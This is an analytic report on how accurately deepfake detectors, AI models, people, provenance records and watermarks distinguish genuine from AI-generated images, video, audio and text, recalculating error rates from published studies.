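In October 2025 Lin and colleagues published a test on 232 images and 173 videos shared on social media since 2018, drawn from a database of mostly American political incidents. Ten hired annotators labelled each item by eye, and specialists in political deepfakes then reviewed the doubtful ones. The researchers tested 12 academic detectors, three detectors from a US defence research programme, nine commercial tools and ten general-purpose models. Where a tool gave only a probability, they counted an item as fake if the probability was above 0.5.

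The best academic and government detectors had an AUC of 0.75 for images and 0.74 for videos. Four commercial tools reached an AUC of about 0.95 on images. Several of the companies advertise 98% or 99% accuracy, but four of the tools tested were right less than 65% of the time.

Because most of the items were fake, only four commercial tools were more accurate on images than a program that always answered "fake", and no commercial tool was more accurate than that program on videos.

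The paper gives accuracy and the missed-fake rate but not the rate of false "fake" calls, which a reader has to calculate. For F3Net, the most accurate academic detector on images, the published figures at a threshold of 0.5 are 89.36% accuracy and 2.89% missed fakes. Let A be the accuracy, m the missed-fake rate, F the number of fakes and G the number of genuine items. The detector gets A × (F + G) items right in total, of which (1 − m) × F are fakes, and the rest must be genuine items. The rate of false "fake" calls is therefore:

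f = 1 − (A × (F + G) − (1 − m) × F) / G

The formula needs F and G. F3Net works on faces, so the researchers dropped images without one, but they don't say how many fake and genuine images remained. The percentages in the table fit only one pair of counts, 173 fakes and 15 genuine images. F3Net was right on 0.8936 × 188 ≈ 168 images and caught 0.9711 × 173 ≈ 168 fakes. It therefore misclassified all 15 genuine images.

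F3Net had 89% accuracy but called all 15 genuine images fake. This result gives 95% confidence that its true rate of false "fake" calls on such images is above 80%. At this threshold, a "fake" verdict from F3Net has a likelihood ratio of about 1, so it is worthless as evidence. Readers could not tell this from F3Net's AUC of 0.72.

The result depends heavily on the number of fake and genuine images used in the formula. The paper's text gives 214 fake and 18 genuine images for the full set, which produces an impossible rate of 103%. Most results for commercial tools fit 200 fakes and 32 genuine images instead, which would give F3Net a rate of 59%. So that readers don't have to infer these counts, a paper should report how many fakes the detector caught and missed, and how many genuine items it accepted and flagged. It should also state the threshold and how the researchers chose it. Inconclusive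 verdicts and files that the detector could not process should be listed separately for each class.

The same calculation gives both error rates for some of the other image detectors:

| Detector | Missed fakes | False "fake" calls |
|---|---|---|
| F3Net (academic) | 5 of 173 (3%) | 15 of 15 (100%) |
| KitwareDetector (government) | 172 of 173 (99%) | 0 of 15 (0%) |
| Reality Defender (commercial) | 11 of 199 (6%) | 4 of 32 (13%) |
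| AI or Not (commercial) | 24 of 200 (12%) | 1 of 32 (3%) |
| Hive (commercial) | 37 of 200 (19%) | 1 of 32 (3%) |

The commercial tools look far better than the other two, but 32 genuine images are too few to establish a low false-positive rate. One false call in 32 is compatible with an underlying rate of up to about 14%. On videos, AI or Not missed 17% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 19 of 32 genuine videos, while Hive missed 66% and wrongly flagged three. Lin and colleagues describe Hive's 66% as a tendency to call real videos fake, but it is the share of fakes that Hive missed (93 of 141). It can't be a share of the 32 genuine videos.

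Among the general-purpose models, GPT-5 had the best AUC, 0.97 for images and 0.85 for videos, but at the threshold of 0.5 it missed 18% of the fake images and 37% of the fake videos. Lin and colleagues suggest that paid models may do well partly because they can look up information online. Most of these fakes dated from 2023 and 2024, so fact-checks of many of them probably existed by the time of the test. A newly published photograph would usually have no fact-checks for a model to find.

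Blurring, compressing or rotating the items barely changed most detectors' AUC. Lin and colleagues think this is because social media platforms had already processed the files. Another reason may be that many of the detectors performed close to chance, so their AUC had little room to fall. The test can't show how results vary between generators, since nobody knows which generator made most of the fakes.

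### DF26 and the newest video generators

*DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) presents a September 2026 dataset that does identify its generators. The researchers began with 271 real videos, each showing one person speaking, for example at a podium or in a studio. A general-purpose model wrote a description of frames from each video, and seven recent generators made matching clips from the description. The three open generators also made clips from the video's first frame, bringing the total to 2,420 fakes. The researchers cut every clip to five seconds, removed the sound, and gave all the clips the same resolution and video format, so that a detector could not rely on differences in these features.

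The nine detectors tested were all trained on FaceForensics++, a face-manipulation dataset from 2019. DFD-FCG had an AUC of 0.94 on an earlier benchmark of face swaps and talking faces, but 0.50 on DF26. The best detector on DF26, GenD-PE, fell from 0.90 to 0.70. Its equal error rate was 36%, so even at a threshold chosen using the correct labels, its "fake" verdict would have a likelihood ratio of less than 2.

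The averages don't show the large differences between generators. The detector PwTF-DVD had an AUC of 0.93 on text-to-video clips from the open generator Wan 2.2, but 0.27 on clips from Google's Veo 3.1. An AUC well below 0.5 means that the detector usually rated genuine videos as more likely to be fake than the actual fakes. Effort, a detector that also flagged many real images in an earlier test, had an AUC of 0.14 on clips from Grok Imagine. Someone who knew this could reverse Effort's verdicts, but a person with a video of unknown origin has no reason to.

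Shykula and colleagues retrained GenD-PE on clips from a single open generator, HunyuanVideo 1.5, and the matching real videos. Its AUC rose from 0.77 to 0.96 on Veo 3.1 and from 0.67 to 0.97 on Grok Imagine, although it had trained on neither. It stayed at about 0.70 on Kling 3.0 and fell from 0.87 to 0.67 on some clips from the LTX generator. When they retrained the detector on LTX clips instead, its average AUC over all generators was lower than before retraining. Old training data therefore explains much of the failure, but adding newer fakes does not reliably fix it.

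Shykula and colleagues report AUCs, equal error rates and precision-recall curves. They don't give error rates at a fixed threshold, so a user can't tell how often any of these detectors would be wrong at its normal setting. They also excluded genuine videos with captions, logos or several faces, so the genuine videos in the test are simpler than many disputed ones.

### The SAFE audio challenge

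The organisers of SAFE, a 2025 competition for detecting synthetic speech, required each detector to answer "real" or "generated", so both error rates are available at thresholds the teams chose themselves. *Synthetic Audio Forensics Evaluation (SAFE) Challenge* (Trapeznikov, Cummer and colleagues, 2025) describes a blind evaluation in which teams uploaded their software to a server without internet access and never saw or heard the test recordings. Twelve teams made more than 700 submissions in the first round.

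The test used 4,200 genuine clips from 21 sources, including podcasts, phone calls and old radio programmes. The fakes came from 13 speech generators. In the first task the fakes were unaltered, and in the second most had been through compression or other common processing. In the third, the organisers disguised the fakes by adding car noise or echo, or by playing them through a loudspeaker and recording the result. The table lists missed fakes, then genuine clips wrongly called fake, for three of the five leading teams.

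| Team | Untouched fakes | Processed fakes | Disguised fakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politecnico di Milano | 21% / 5% | 33% / 7% | 61% / 8% |
| Purdue University | 26% / 20% | 56% / 10% | 40% / 50% |
| Hangzhou Dianzi University | 14% / 51% | 8% / 77% | 19% / 79% |

All three tasks used the same genuine clips, but Purdue's rate of false "fake" calls went from 20% to 10% and then to 50%, so the team's changes to its software or threshold must have caused the swings. The Hangzhou team deliberately accepted many false calls, arguing that missing a fake usually does more harm. That may suit a bank's phone line, but with these error rates a "fake" verdict has a likelihood ratio of only 1.7, even on an untouched recording.

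The organisers processed only the fakes, so they did not measure how detectors handle a genuine recording that someone has compressed or played into another phone. People often save a voicemail that way before a dispute. A detector that treats room echo as a sign of disguise could do well in SAFE's third task and still wrongly reject many such recordings.

The Milan detector's accuracy also varied widely between generators and between sources of genuine speech. Trapeznikov and colleagues publish the average of the two success rates for each generator and each genuine source, from which one can estimate the separate error rates. The detector missed about 1% of untouched fakes from ElevenLabs, a popular commercial generator, but about 59% of those from Edge and 53% of those from Zonos. It wrongly flagged about 55% of the clips from a collection of Arabic speech, which account for roughly half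 of its false alarms, and hardly any from most other sources. The organisers suggest that detectors may have trained on too little speech in less common languages. This does not explain Milan's result very well, since its detector raised almost no false alarms on Russian, Japanese or Mandarin. The cause could be something else about the Arabic recordings.

### Government test programmes

NIST is preparing its own forensic evaluation. According to NIST's *Guardians of Forensic Evidence* page, the US government's 2025 AI Action Plan recommended that NIST consider turning the project into a formal guideline and a voluntary benchmark for forensic work. The project's goals include repeated evaluations and comparisons between years, which single benchmarks rarely offer.

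NIST's current plan, on its *GenAI* page for 2026, starts with realistic AI-generated images of people who do not exist, which avoids putting real people into fakes. NIST's staff then swap faces or bodies, change the setting, and alter some images to fool detectors while keeping them convincing to people. Because even the unaltered images are AI-generated, NIST will also need real photographs if it wants to measure how often detectors wrongly call real images fake. The earlier *2025 NIST GenAI (Pilot) Evaluation Plan for Image Generators* (Awad, Iyer and colleagues, 2025) covered only wholly generated images and left out AI edits, such as sharpening, that do not change an image's meaning.

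Britain announced a framework for evaluating deepfake detectors on 5 February 2026. According to the UK government's *Government leads global fight against deepfake threats*, it will test detectors against threats such as fraud, impersonation and sexual abuse, and then set expectations for industry. In January, Microsoft hosted a related four-day challenge in which more than 350 participants, including Interpol, had to sort real, fake and partly manipulated media in scenarios such as election security and forged documents. The UK government's *Science-led collaboration against deepfakes*, from two weeks after the announcement, describes the framework's results as still to come. Neither NIST's forensic evaluation nor the British framework appears to have published error rates by early December 2026.

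Microsoft also helped build a public dataset with Northwestern University and the human rights organisation WITNESS, though neither British announcement mentions it. Roca, Postiglione and colleagues (2025) argue in *Introducing the MNW Benchmark for AI Forensics* that a few examples from many generators are more useful than millions from a few. The first version has more than 50,000 items, including 250 images from each of 43 image generators, 10 clips from each of 27 video generators, and 40,000 audio clips, of which 30,000 are altered copies of the other 10,000. Microsoft dates the latest update to spring 2026.

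This design is good for finding a generator that a detector fails on, but not for measuring a low error rate. A detector that catches all 10 clips from one video generator could still miss up to about 26% of that generator's output. Apart from some real cases that WITNESS contributed, the items are fakes, so the dataset provides little evidence of how often detectors call authentic items fake. Roca and colleagues advise buyers not to test commercial tools with it, because vendors can train on it.

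### Next year's evidence

A benchmark can show which detectors do better on one kind of material, but the ranking may not hold for other kinds. DFD-FCG ranked first of nine on the earlier face benchmark and eighth on DF26, while the detector ranked last on the earlier benchmark rose to fourth. Rankings are therefore most useful to buyers when the test material resembles their own.

Benchmarks are more dependable for finding a detector's weaknesses than for estimating its error rate. In *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, background music raised retrained detectors' miss rate on fake audio by 26 percentage points. Detectors also made many errors on videos in which only some of the faces were fake. An organisation that knows this can refuse to rely on a detector for recordings with music, even without knowing the exact error rate.

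No benchmark can establish how often a detector will miss fakes in next year's evidence. A confidence interval accounts for chance in sampling the test items from a larger set of similar ones, but not for unreleased generators or forgers who keep trying until a fake passes. SAFE gives a rough idea of how much familiarity with the test helps. The Milan team's first submission averaged 52% over the two success rates, barely better than guessing, and its last reached 87% after repeated feedback. No team's first submission reached 65%. Some of those first submissions may have been little more than trial uploads, but a detector facing new evidence gets no feedback.

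The rate of false "fake" calls should go out of date more slowly, because a new generator cannot change how an existing detector scores a genuine photograph. New phones and editing software can change those scores, but a buyer can obtain them for testing, unlike fakes from generators that do not exist yet. Many benchmarks, however, lack enough genuine items. DF26 has 271 genuine videos, so even a detector that accepted all of them could have a true rate of false calls of up to 1.1%. An insurer could fill this gap by having its staff photograph a few thousand cars and kitchens on ordinary phones.

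## Experiments that give people and AI models the same evidence

Testing a detector on photographs of staff cars and kitchens would show how often it rejects genuine pictures, but not whether a claims handler would do better. *Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, June 2026) compared people and AI models on pictures of the kind customers submit in consumer and insurance disputes. The Montreal researchers took 200 genuine photographs from public collections and web searches, 20 in each of ten categories such as car damage, spoiled food and receipts. They left out studio-quality shots and kept blurred and badly framed ones. GPT-4o then wrote a description of each photograph, and six image generators each made one picture from every description, producing 1,200 fakes.

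Each of 136 adults without forensic training judged ten genuine pictures and ten fakes. They knew some pictures might be AI-generated and could not zoom in. For each picture, they could answer "real", "synthetic" or "unsure". Four general-purpose models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-VL) each judged all 1,400 pictures once, with the same choice of answers. People answered "unsure" about 5% of the time and the models almost never did. The error rates exclude "unsure" answers.

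### What people got wrong

People were right 64.8% of the time. They called 35.8% of the genuine photographs fake and accepted 34.6% of the fakes. They rejected at least 27.5% of the genuine photographs in every category, and 51.3% of the genuine receipts. Participants who wrongly rejected a receipt often pointed to creases, warping or badly aligned text, which are normal on thermal paper. Participants also missed fewer fakes among receipts than in most categories, so they seem to have been more suspicious of receipts overall. At these rates, a lay person's "fake" verdict on a receipt has a likelihood ratio of only 1.4.

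The generator mattered more than the category. The table gives the share of fakes caught.

| Generator | People | Average of the four models |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-Plus | 93.0% | 97.6% |
| Hunyuan-Image-3.0 | 83.1% | 86.4% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image | 62.4% | 40.3% |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 52.5% | 14.8% |
| Flux-2-Max | 51.0% | 19.8% |
| Gemini-3-Pro-Image | 48.5% | 5.9% |

People called 48.5% of the hardest generator's images fake, compared with 35.8% of genuine photographs. Their "fake" verdict therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1.4 even for this generator, which is very weak evidence but not quite worthless. Tan and colleagues describe the 48.5% as no better than chance, which is a little too harsh, because someone tossing a coin would also have called half of the genuine photographs fake.

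The participants were online volunteers, and 69 of the 205 who started did not finish. Nearly all the written comments were in Chinese, so the results may not hold for claims handlers elsewhere. Participants also saw no case file, and half of their pictures were fake, which may have made them more suspicious than they would be at work.

### What no false calls in 200 photographs can show

None of the four models called any of the 200 genuine photographs fake. By the rule of three, each model's true rate of false "fake" calls could still be as high as about 1.5%. Pooling the models' 800 verdicts would lower this bound to about 0.4% only if the verdicts were independent, and they probably are not, because a photograph that is easy for one model is probably easy for the others. For receipts alone, the bound is about 14%, because the test had only 20 genuine ones. The photographs came from public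 sources, so some may also have been in the models' training data.

A "genuine" verdict from these models can be nearly useless. The average model accepted all the genuine photographs and 94.1% of the fakes from Gemini-3-Pro-Image, so the likelihood ratio of fake to genuine is about 0.94. If a picture has a 50% chance of being such a fake, the verdict lowers that probability only to 48.5%. For a fake from Qwen-Image-Plus, the same verdict would lower it to about 2%. The user doesn't know which generator a forger used, and a forger who has read the study would choose Gemini-3-Pro-Image.

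The rare "fake" verdicts are better evidence. The average model caught 44.1% of the fakes across all six generators, so even if it wrongly called 1.5% of genuine items fake, the likelihood ratio of a "fake" verdict would be about 29. For the hardest generator, the ratio would be only about 4.

The study's overall accuracy figures make the models look worse than people because six in seven of the pictures the models judged were fake, compared with half of those that people judged. GPT-5.1 was right on 42% of its pictures and Gemini 3 Flash on 64%. If genuine and fake pictures count equally, the four models score between 66% and 79%, and people 65%. The comparison of confidence has the same flaw. GPT-5.1 was right on only 29% of the verdicts in which it was most confident, but it would have scored higher on a set with more genuine photographs.

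Tan and colleagues think the models detect more than their verdicts reflect, and that a different threshold could in principle narrow the gap. When they combined each verdict with its stated confidence into a score, Gemini 3 Flash had an AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.69 for people. However, most of the 0.81 comes from the 57.8% of fakes that the model caught, all of which score above every genuine photograph. That leaves the missed fakes outscoring genuine photographs only (0.81 − 0.578) / 0.422, or about 55%, of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so lowering the threshold on these scores would catch few more fakes without also flagging many genuine photographs. A finer score than a seven-point confidence scale might separate missed fakes from genuine photographs better.

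Three trained detectors did even worse on the fakes. The best detected 9.2% of them, and UnivFD detected none of the 1,200, although it had labeled nearly every genuine image in *Deepfake-Eval-2024* as fake.

Other general-purpose models do reject genuine photographs. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models, most of them newer than those in the Montreal study, on 66 real portraits and 132 AI-generated versions of them. Claude Opus 4.8 classified 45 of the real portraits as AI-generated. Claude Fable 5 identified every fake but wrongly flagged 15 real portraits, while GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly flagged one and missed 13% of the fakes. The best models were more accurate than the 1,667 adults who had judged the same pool of portraits and were right 85% of the time.

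Kim and colleagues also ran each model six times with different labelled examples in the prompt. On average, a model changed its answer at least once on about a quarter of the portraits, partly because the examples changed and partly because some models give different answers to identical prompts. This is another reason to retest a model whenever its prompt changes.

### Six public tools and one investigator

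Rettinger, Beaumont and colleagues (2026), in *How Effective Are Publicly Accessible Deepfake Detection Tools?*, tested six free tools in March 2026 with two investigators experienced in analysing images for law enforcement. Three were forensic tools, which display maps of an image's noise or compression and leave the verdict to the investigator. The other three were AI classifiers, which give a verdict. One investigator also judged the images given to the classifiers by eye, using only zoom, before seeing any tool's result. The counts in the table were calculated from the published percentages.

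| Verdict from | Missed fakes | False "fake" calls |
|---|---|---|
| Forensically (forensic) | 11 of 63 (17%) | 11 of 37 (30%) |
| FotoForensics (forensic) | 10 of 63 (16%) | 16 of 37 (43%) |
| InVID & WeVerify (forensic) | 8 of 63 (13%) | 23 of 37 (62%) |
| FaceOnLive (classifier) | 27 of 90 (30%) | 5 of 60 (8%) |
| Bitmind (classifier) | 43 of 90 (48%) | 5 of 60 (8%) |
| DecopyAI (classifier) | 47 of 90 (52%) | 4 of 60 (7%) |
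| Investigator by eye | 5 of 90 (6%) | 4 of 60 (7%) |

The forensic tools led the investigators to reject many genuine images. Some of these images were edited photographs that the researchers still counted as real, and ordinary resizing or recompression can leave the same traces as forgery. The classifiers raised fewer false alarms but missed many fakes, including all ten from HeyGen, a commercial service that makes talking avatars.

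Rettinger and colleagues conclude that human evaluators substantially outperform all six tools. The comparison with the forensic tools is weak, because those tools ran on a different set of 100 images. The investigator did better than the classifiers only at catching fakes, since both wrongly called practically the same number of genuine images fake. The investigator is also just one person, whose four errors on 60 genuine images are compatible with a true error rate of up to about 16%. Many of the fakes also came from older generators, which left visible flaws in eyes and teeth that newer ones may not leave.

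People vary too much in how well they detect fakes for one investigator's results to represent everyone's. *SynCred-Bench* (2026) lists separate results for 17 people who judged AI-generated and real images. Each person wrongly called between 12% and 68% of the real images fake, and caught between 36% and 88% of the fakes. An organisation that relies on human review should therefore test its own reviewers.

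### When verifiers make the same mistakes

The investigator and FaceOnLive agreed on about 115 of the 150 images, and when they agreed they were right 97% of the time. How reliable agreement is in other cases depends on how often the two verifiers make the same errors.

Suppose two verifiers each miss 20% of fakes. If their errors are independent, both miss the same fake 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. If they fail on exactly the same items, both miss 20%, and the second verifier adds nothing. For cases in between, let m be the share that each misses and ρ the correlation between their errors, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones:

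share missed by both = m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

With a correlation of 0.5, both miss the same 12% of fakes. Someone who multiplies the likelihood ratios of two "genuine" verdicts assumes the errors are independent, which would make that figure 4%, and could overstate the evidence by up to a factor of five.

In the Montreal study, the models tended to get the same pictures right, with correlations between 0.66 and 0.84 for each pair. All four missed the same 38.8% of the fakes, whereas Tan and colleagues calculate that four independent models with the same average performance would all have missed about 10%. If the models' errors were independent only within each generator, the expected share is 29%, found by multiplying the four miss rates for each generator and averaging over the six. About two-thirds of the excess therefore arises because the same generators are hard for every model, and the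 rest because the models also fail on the same individual pictures.

A panel of these four models would be little better than its best member against a forger who used Gemini-3-Pro-Image, the generator whose fakes were hardest to detect. Gemini 3 Flash, the best of the four on those fakes, missed 86% of them. Even if the models had erred independently, all four would have missed the same 78% of the fakes.

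Buying models from different companies does not solve this. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied AI judges that choose the better of two written answers. They calculate the effective size of a panel of n judges as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the judges' errors. This is the number of independent judges that would give an equally uncertain average error rate. For three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, ρ was 0.56 on one dataset, which gives an effective size of about 1.4. The same formula gives the four Montreal models an effective size between 1.1 and 1.3. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a similar loss on another text task. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, while independent errors would have produced less than one such item. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models shared far fewer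 errors with small open models, but adding these weaker models to a panel did not always make its majority vote more accurate.

People's correctness correlated much less with the models', at 0.26 to 0.34. One picture in the study, of burnt toast on a plate beside freshly diced tomatoes, shows why they might differ. A participant rejected it because nobody would serve the two together. All four models accepted it with high confidence, and GPT-5.1 cited its natural textures and lighting.

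But people and models are less independent than the low correlation suggests. Each fake had only about one human verdict on average, so its human score depended heavily on chance, which lowers any correlation. People also made many errors on genuine photographs, where the models made none. On the fakes alone, people and models had trouble with the same four generators.

Asking more people does not necessarily help either, because majority voting makes a group more accurate only on items that most of its members get right. *Beyond Seeing Is Believing* (Soprano, Cioci and Mizzaro, 2026) collected ten verdicts on each of 48 videos from one deepfake dataset. Individuals wrongly flagged genuine videos 22.5% of the time and missed 54.7% of the fakes. Majority voting wrongly flagged only one of the 12 genuine videos but missed 26 of the 36 fakes, or 72%. The increase in missed fakes can be explained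 without correlated errors. Ties counted as "genuine", so ten independent voters who each miss 54.7% of fakes would reach the wrong verdict on about 73% of them.

### Combining people and models

Tan and colleagues propose combining trained human review, model screening and provenance records. They report that people were right and most models wrong on 18.8% of the pictures, models were right and most people wrong on 10.4%, and both were wrong on 15.2%. Always choosing the correct side when people and models disagreed would therefore give the right answer on 84.8% of the pictures, but the study provides no method for doing so.

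A real procedure needs a rule for when the person and the model disagree. The study did not test one, but its error rates can be used to estimate how such a rule would perform. The table's estimates are for one lay person and one average model, assuming that their errors are independent for pictures from the same generator.

| Rule | Missed fakes, all generators | Missed fakes, hardest generator | False "fake" calls |
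|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 35% | 52% | 36% |
| Model alone | 56% | 94% | 0% |
| Fake if either says so | 26% | 48% | 36% |
| Fake only if both say so | 65% | 97% | 0% |
| Second person breaks ties | 42% | 74% | 13% |

The true rates behind the zeros could be as high as 1.5%. The 13% figure is based on the assumption that two people err independently on genuine photographs, which is optimistic because many people distrust a creased receipt. No rule in the table both catches most fakes from the hardest-to-detect generator and keeps false calls low, so combining lay people's judgments with these models' would not be enough to decide a disputed claim.

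The rule in the last row comes from Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*. A person and an AI system judge separately, and a second person decides when they disagree. Berger and colleagues tested the rule by recombining more than 41,000 existing human judgements from ten datasets, one of them on deepfake videos. It was on average 4.5 percentage points more accurate than showing a person the AI's verdict and letting them decide. When the AI was wrong, the rule was about 12 points less accurate, because the second person often made the same mistake as the AI. The AI was right 77% of the time in these datasets, so the gains outweighed the losses. The models were almost always wrong about the fakes made with Gemini-3-Pro-Image, so the rule could easily be the less accurate option there.

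Showing reviewers the model's verdict first also has a drawback. In a lie-detection experiment, people advised by a model with 90% accuracy were right only 76% of the time (*Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, 2025).

The human reviewers in the Montreal proposal would be trained, unlike the Montreal participants. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) reports that training helped analysts tell real images from generated ones. Tan and colleagues' comments on receipts suggest that training should cover which flaws are normal, since participants already looked for odd text. Nobody has yet tested trained reviewers on the Montreal pictures.

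### What provenance records add

C2PA is the main standard for provenance records, which are signed histories of a file's origin, edits and any use of AI. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) points out that the standard's only security claims are that a checker can detect tampering with the record and changes to certain parts of the file. Changes to the parts the record excludes can go unnoticed. Someone could also photograph a good print of a fake with a camera that signs its photos and get a valid record of that photograph.

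Most disputed photographs will arrive without a record. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads remove it. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) argues that treating a missing record as suspicious would require people to attach records to all content and websites to preserve them. If no fake carries a valid record and 5% of genuine photographs arrive with one, a missing record has a likelihood ratio of 1 / 0.95, or about 1.05, which is practically no evidence of forgery. If 95% of genuine photographs arrive with one instead, the ratio is 1 / 0.05, or 20. Until records are that common, a rule against unsigned photographs would mostly penalise people who have older phones or who sent their pictures through a messaging app.

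A watermark can survive some of the processing that removes a record, and *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) suggests using it to reconnect a picture with a fuller record stored elsewhere. But Tan and colleagues note that a forger can remove a watermark by having a second model lightly repaint the picture. A watermark may not help a chatbot either, since Salamon, Franqueira and Li (2026), in *Beyond Generation*, found that Gemini's accuracy was 10% lower on pictures with an invisible SynthID watermark than on clean ones.

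The Montreal study did not test provenance records, and all its fakes were wholly generated pictures. A real photograph of a customer's phone with a crack added is a different problem, because most of the picture is genuine. When neither people nor models can judge a picture, the remaining option is to ask for other evidence. Merchants interviewed for *Generative AI-Enabled Refund Fraud in Chinese E-Commerce* (2026) ask customers to photograph the damage from more angles, because generators often fail to keep an object's shape consistent between views. That check will weaken as generators improve, but asking the customer to return the item does not depend on a picture.

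## What happens when detectors are used on real disputes

People who use a verifier in a real dispute seldom know whether the evidence is authentic. A wrong verdict is usually discovered only if somebody objects and can prove it wrong, so most data from real use consists of individual mistakes. Watermark readers are a partial exception, because their designers can calculate how often chance alone will produce a false verdict of "fake".

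### How a watermark's error rate follows from its design

The calculation is simplest for text, where "genuine" usually means that a person wrote it. In *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, Tamim and Khan (2026) tested three text watermarks, including one called KGW. For each token (a word or piece of a word) that a language model writes with KGW, a secret rule uses the previous token to divide the vocabulary into marked and unmarked tokens, and the model favours the marked ones. Anyone who has the rule can later count the marked tokens in a text.

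Suppose a text has T words, of which G are marked, and γ is the share of marked words expected by chance. A person who doesn't know the rule would use about γT marked words. If each word is an independent draw, the standard deviation of that number is √(Tγ(1−γ)). The detector calculates how many standard deviations the actual count is above the expected one:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))

If γ is 0.5, a 200-word text should contain about 100 marked words, with a standard deviation of about 7. A cut-off of z = 4 then flags texts with 129 or more marked words. For a long text, z roughly follows the normal distribution, which exceeds 4 with a probability of 0.00003. A university that checked 100,000 essays written by people would therefore expect to wrongly call about three of them fake.

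The figure of 3 in 100,000 holds only if γ is right for the author. KGW changes its list of marked words at every position, but Unigram, another of the three watermarks, uses one fixed list. Someone whose subject or style favours words on that list will exceed the expected share even without using AI. If a person's true share is 55% instead of 50%, the chance that a 200-word text contains at least 129 marked words rises to about 0.4%, more than 100 times the intended rate.

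The calculation assumes that each pair of words is independent evidence, which isn't true when text repeats. Under KGW, the same pair always gives the same result, so a contract that repeats its clauses provides less evidence than its length suggests. If every pair in a 200-word text occurs twice, the chance of a wrong flag is about 0.2%. A detector can avoid most of this problem by counting each pair once. The calculation also assumes a single test. If a university checks each essay for ten companies' watermarks, it should expect about 30 wrong flags in 100,000 essays instead of three.

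None of this covers watermarks that get into a text by other means. A student's text may contain one because it openly quotes a chatbot's answer at length. Tamim and Khan cite research in which attackers forged a watermark, and research in which models acquired one by training on a watermarked model's output.

The cut-off also determines how much AI text the detector misses, and it misses short texts far more often than long ones. Suppose the watermark raises the share of marked words from 50% to 70%. A 200-word text then passes the cut-off about 96% of the time, but a 50-word text, which needs 40 marked words to pass, does so only about 8% of the time.

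### A small test of three text watermarks

Tamim and Khan's July 2026 study used texts of only 50 tokens. For each watermark, they generated 30 marked texts and had a small language model paraphrase them repeatedly. They also ran the detectors on controls, which were unwatermarked human texts reworded by the same kind of paraphrasing. The third watermarking method, SynthID-Text, was an open-source version of Google's text watermark.

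| Watermark | Marked texts detected | Controls wrongly flagged | Paraphrases of detected texts that lost the mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| KGW | 9 of 30 | 0 of 237 | 100 of 100 |
| Unigram | 5 of 30 | 0 of 237 | 41 of 41 |
| SynthID-Text | 6 of 30 | 10 of 184 | 58 of 59 |

The SynthID-Text detector wrongly flagged 5.4% of its controls (95% interval 3.0% to 9.7%), including a standard sentence from typing tests. The calculated rate of 3 in 100,000 doesn't apply here because it assumes a z cut-off of 4. This detector instead averaged a score over the text and used a threshold of 0.5, with an inconclusive zone of 0.03 on either side. Because it detected 20% of marked texts and flagged 5.4% of controls, a "watermarked" verdict has a likelihood ratio of less than 4.

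KGW and Unigram did use a cut-off of 4 and flagged none of the 237 controls, but that is far too few controls to confirm the calculated rate of about 3 in 100,000. Tamim and Khan's upper bound is 1.6%, about 500 times higher. By the rule of three, lowering the bound to the calculated rate would take about 95,000 controls with no flags. If several controls were paraphrases of the same original, even 1.6% is too low.

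The texts were short, which makes the missed marks less surprising. For SynthID-Text, 24 of the 30 marked texts fell in the inconclusive zone, and the study counts all 24 as missed. Nearly all the scores were between 0.487 and 0.558, so moving the threshold by 10% reversed 93.6% of the verdicts.

Paraphrasing removed the watermark almost every time, although the 100 paraphrases of KGW-watermarked text came from at most nine originals. Even so, the absence of a watermark is very weak evidence that a person wrote something, since free software can reword an essay in seconds.

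Tamim and Khan also compared the watermarks with five factors that American federal courts consider when judging scientific evidence. None satisfied more than two factors, and all three failed the one on known error rates. Yet Unigram reached the 40 points needed for a conditional pass on the researchers' own 60-point checklist, even though it had missed 25 of its 30 marked texts. Tamim and Khan rightly present this as a warning about checklists. Their results don't establish how well Google's production system works or how any of the three watermarks would perform on a full-length essay.

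### Google's SynthID Detector and the politicians' pictures

Google's image watermark uses two neural networks, so the word-counting formula does not give its error rate. Until October 2026, most people could check for the watermark only by asking Gemini, which added errors of its own. In July, Lead Stories (2026), a fact-checking site, found that when a user gave Gemini two files in the same chat, the result for the first could carry over to the second. Gemini missed the watermark in a video after checking an unmarked image, and it reported a watermark in a real file after checking an AI-generated one. Several staff members reproduced the pattern with other files. Testing each file in a new chat would not have revealed this fault.

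On 7 October, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (Kohli, 2026) announced a separate site for checking files without the chatbot. Two weeks later, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) reported that the new detector had labelled five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI. The people who posted them said the images were not AI-made or AI-edited. Google updated the detector after the investigation.

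Full Fact seems right to call the images only "apparently real". A politician's word is not ground truth, and the person who posted a picture may not know whether a colleague or a phone edited it. "Made or edited" is also a broad category. According to Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, a detected watermark means that Google's AI created or edited all or part of the item, so the detector can be right about the watermark even if the picture shows a real event.

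Al-Monitor (2026) carried a report about a picture of a huge blaze near Erbil airport in Iraq after Iranian strikes on 1 March 2026. According to the report, SynthID had detected Google's AI in the picture, but the picture was an enhanced version of a genuine image. Someone who wanted to discredit a real photograph could deliberately run it through an AI editor and circulate the watermarked copy.

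The original camera files of the five politicians' pictures would help show which explanation is right. If the detector flags an untouched original, it is reporting a watermark that isn't there. If it flags only the posted version, a change made after the picture was taken probably added the watermark or caused a false detection.

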